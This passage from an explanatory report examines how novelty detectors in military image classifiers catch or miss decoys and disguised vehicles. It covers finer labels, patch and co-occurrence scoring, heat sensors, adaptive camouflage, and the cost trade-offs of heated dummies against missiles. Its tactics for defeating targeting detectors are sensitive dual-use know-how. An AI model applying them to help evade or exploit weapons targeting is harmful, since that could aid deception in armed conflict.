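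PLUS measures only the 16 directions, so a modified vehicle that differs only in other directions gets an ordinary d(x). So does a decoy that copies the features most typical of its target. PLUS also needs enough pictures of each class to estimate how much the class varies. The covariance matrix for 16 directions has 136 separate entries, and Shin and Kim used up to 300 pictures per class, whereas Inkawhich's radar classifier had 25 or fewer.

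### Finer labels

More detailed labels can make a network keep differences that it would otherwise discard. In the linear model of Long and colleagues, a classifier with k classes responds to at most k − 1 directions, those that separate the class centres. With only the labels "tank", "truck" and "launcher", it can use at most two directions. If engineers split these three classes into ten specific types, it can use up to nine, so there are more directions along which a new type of launcher might differ.

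Long and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a non-linear network's sensitivity to irrelevant directions shrinks towards zero as its training error does. More training on the same coarse labels may therefore make close novelties harder to detect.

The earlier dog-breed experiment supports this theory. More specific names also help CLIP-type detectors. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) treated terriers as familiar and other dogs as novel. Detection improved when the lists of names contained specific breeds instead of broad categories, and improved again when the researchers added names of close novelties.

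Finer labels do not guarantee that a detector will catch a new type, because the new type may differ in a way that none of the known types do. In Lee and Kim's radar tests, two scores did best with the network that had learned the fewest vehicle types. Experts must also agree on detailed labels, and the confusion over the RS-26 and Oreshnik suggests that this can be difficult for missiles.

### Another measurement

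An additional measurement can reveal a difference that no score computed from the original features could recover, and some measurements can be taken from the same picture. For example, a patch of the picture can preserve a small detail that a summary of the whole picture loses. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven scores that used only the known names, and the one that also examined small patches had the lowest miss rate on four of the eight networks.

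An object's surroundings can also help a detector. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a method that divides a picture's features into parts, has a classifier name each part, and compares the combination with those in the training pictures. In one example, a dog and a shark appear together in the sea. An ordinary model focused on the dog and assigned its answer 52.9% confidence, while the new method assigned 20.8%.

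On ImageNet, AUROC was only 2.1 points higher than a recent rival method's with one network and 0.7 points higher with another. Near novelties also appeared in familiar combinations more often than far ones. A decoy maker can exploit this by putting a dummy launcher where a real one would stand.

A separate sensor, such as a heat camera, is the most direct way to detect a good visual copy. It is also the most expensive, because every drone or missile that has to detect the copy needs the sensor or a reliable link to one.

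### When the opponent adapts

All the tests above used fixed novelties. An opponent who learns that a decoy no longer works can change it, and a detector trained specifically on the old version may then do worse than a general one.

The single-measurement example makes this concrete. Suppose a decoy reads 3 standard deviations too high, and engineers who have captured one set the detector to flag only high values. The maker then changes the material, so that the decoy reads 3 too low. With 5% false alarms in each case, these are the miss rates:

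| Detector | Old decoy | Changed decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags high values, after training on the old decoy | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Flags both high and low values | 15% | 15% |

Training on the old decoy brought a modest gain but created a complete blind spot. Running a general novelty score alongside any detector for known decoys is therefore safer, though the two together raise more false alarms unless engineers tighten their thresholds.

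The striped Russian trucks show a similar cycle with camouflage. RNL reports that Russian forces keep testing new patterns and that Ukrainian forces confirm they keep adapting. The outcome depends on which side is faster. If retraining takes 10 days, the classifier is out of date a third of the time when a new pattern appears every 30 days, and always out of date when the pattern changes every week.

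Better networks could shorten the delay. Fort and colleagues needed only one to ten pictures per class to separate CIFAR novelties, whereas Humphreys expects dazzle paint to require thousands. The tasks differ, since the drone has to recognise a painted truck, not just flag it as unusual. Still, a broadly trained network might need far fewer pictures than one trained from scratch. Adding a name to a CLIP-type detector is even faster, if the network has already learned what the named thing looks like.

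Adding a novelty detector also gives an opponent one more component to attack, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

An opponent can copy each new channel, but only at a cost. Suppose a dummy vehicle costs $10,000 and, if the defence accepts it as real, draws a missile worth $200,000. The detector uses the camera and heat limits from the earlier example. The maker can add a heater for $5,000:

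| What the detector checks | Dummy | Cost of the dummy | Chance that it passes | Average value of missiles wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Unheated | $10,000 | 95% | $190,000 |
| Camera and heat | Unheated | $10,000 | 22% | $44,000 |
| Camera and heat | Heated | $15,000 | 95% | $190,000 |

Checking for heat helps a great deal until the maker adds a heater to the dummy. The defence then wastes another $146,000 worth of missiles per dummy on average, so the heater is worth buying at any price below that. If the defence instead uses interceptors that cost $2,500 each, even a perfect dummy costs more to build than the defence wastes on it.

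Those who think it is enough to make decoys more expensive can point out that a dummy that gives off heat, reflects radar, transmits and moves also needs power, maintenance and a crew. An army can therefore field fewer of these dummies and move them less easily, and at some point it might as well build a real vehicle. This approach works if the detector makes good copies scarce, even if it misses some. A defender who keeps some sensors secret can also make the opponent spend effort faking signals that nobody checks.

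However, copying is often cheap once someone has worked out how to do it. A recorded radio signal costs almost nothing to replay, and a factory can put the same reflector in thousands of drones. But the defender may have to fit a new sensor to every weapon. Better scoring can't help once the copy matches the original in every channel the defender measures.

Making a disguise more expensive also offers little protection when a single error is disastrous. An attacker with one nuclear warhead may accept a very expensive disguise, and needs it to work only once.
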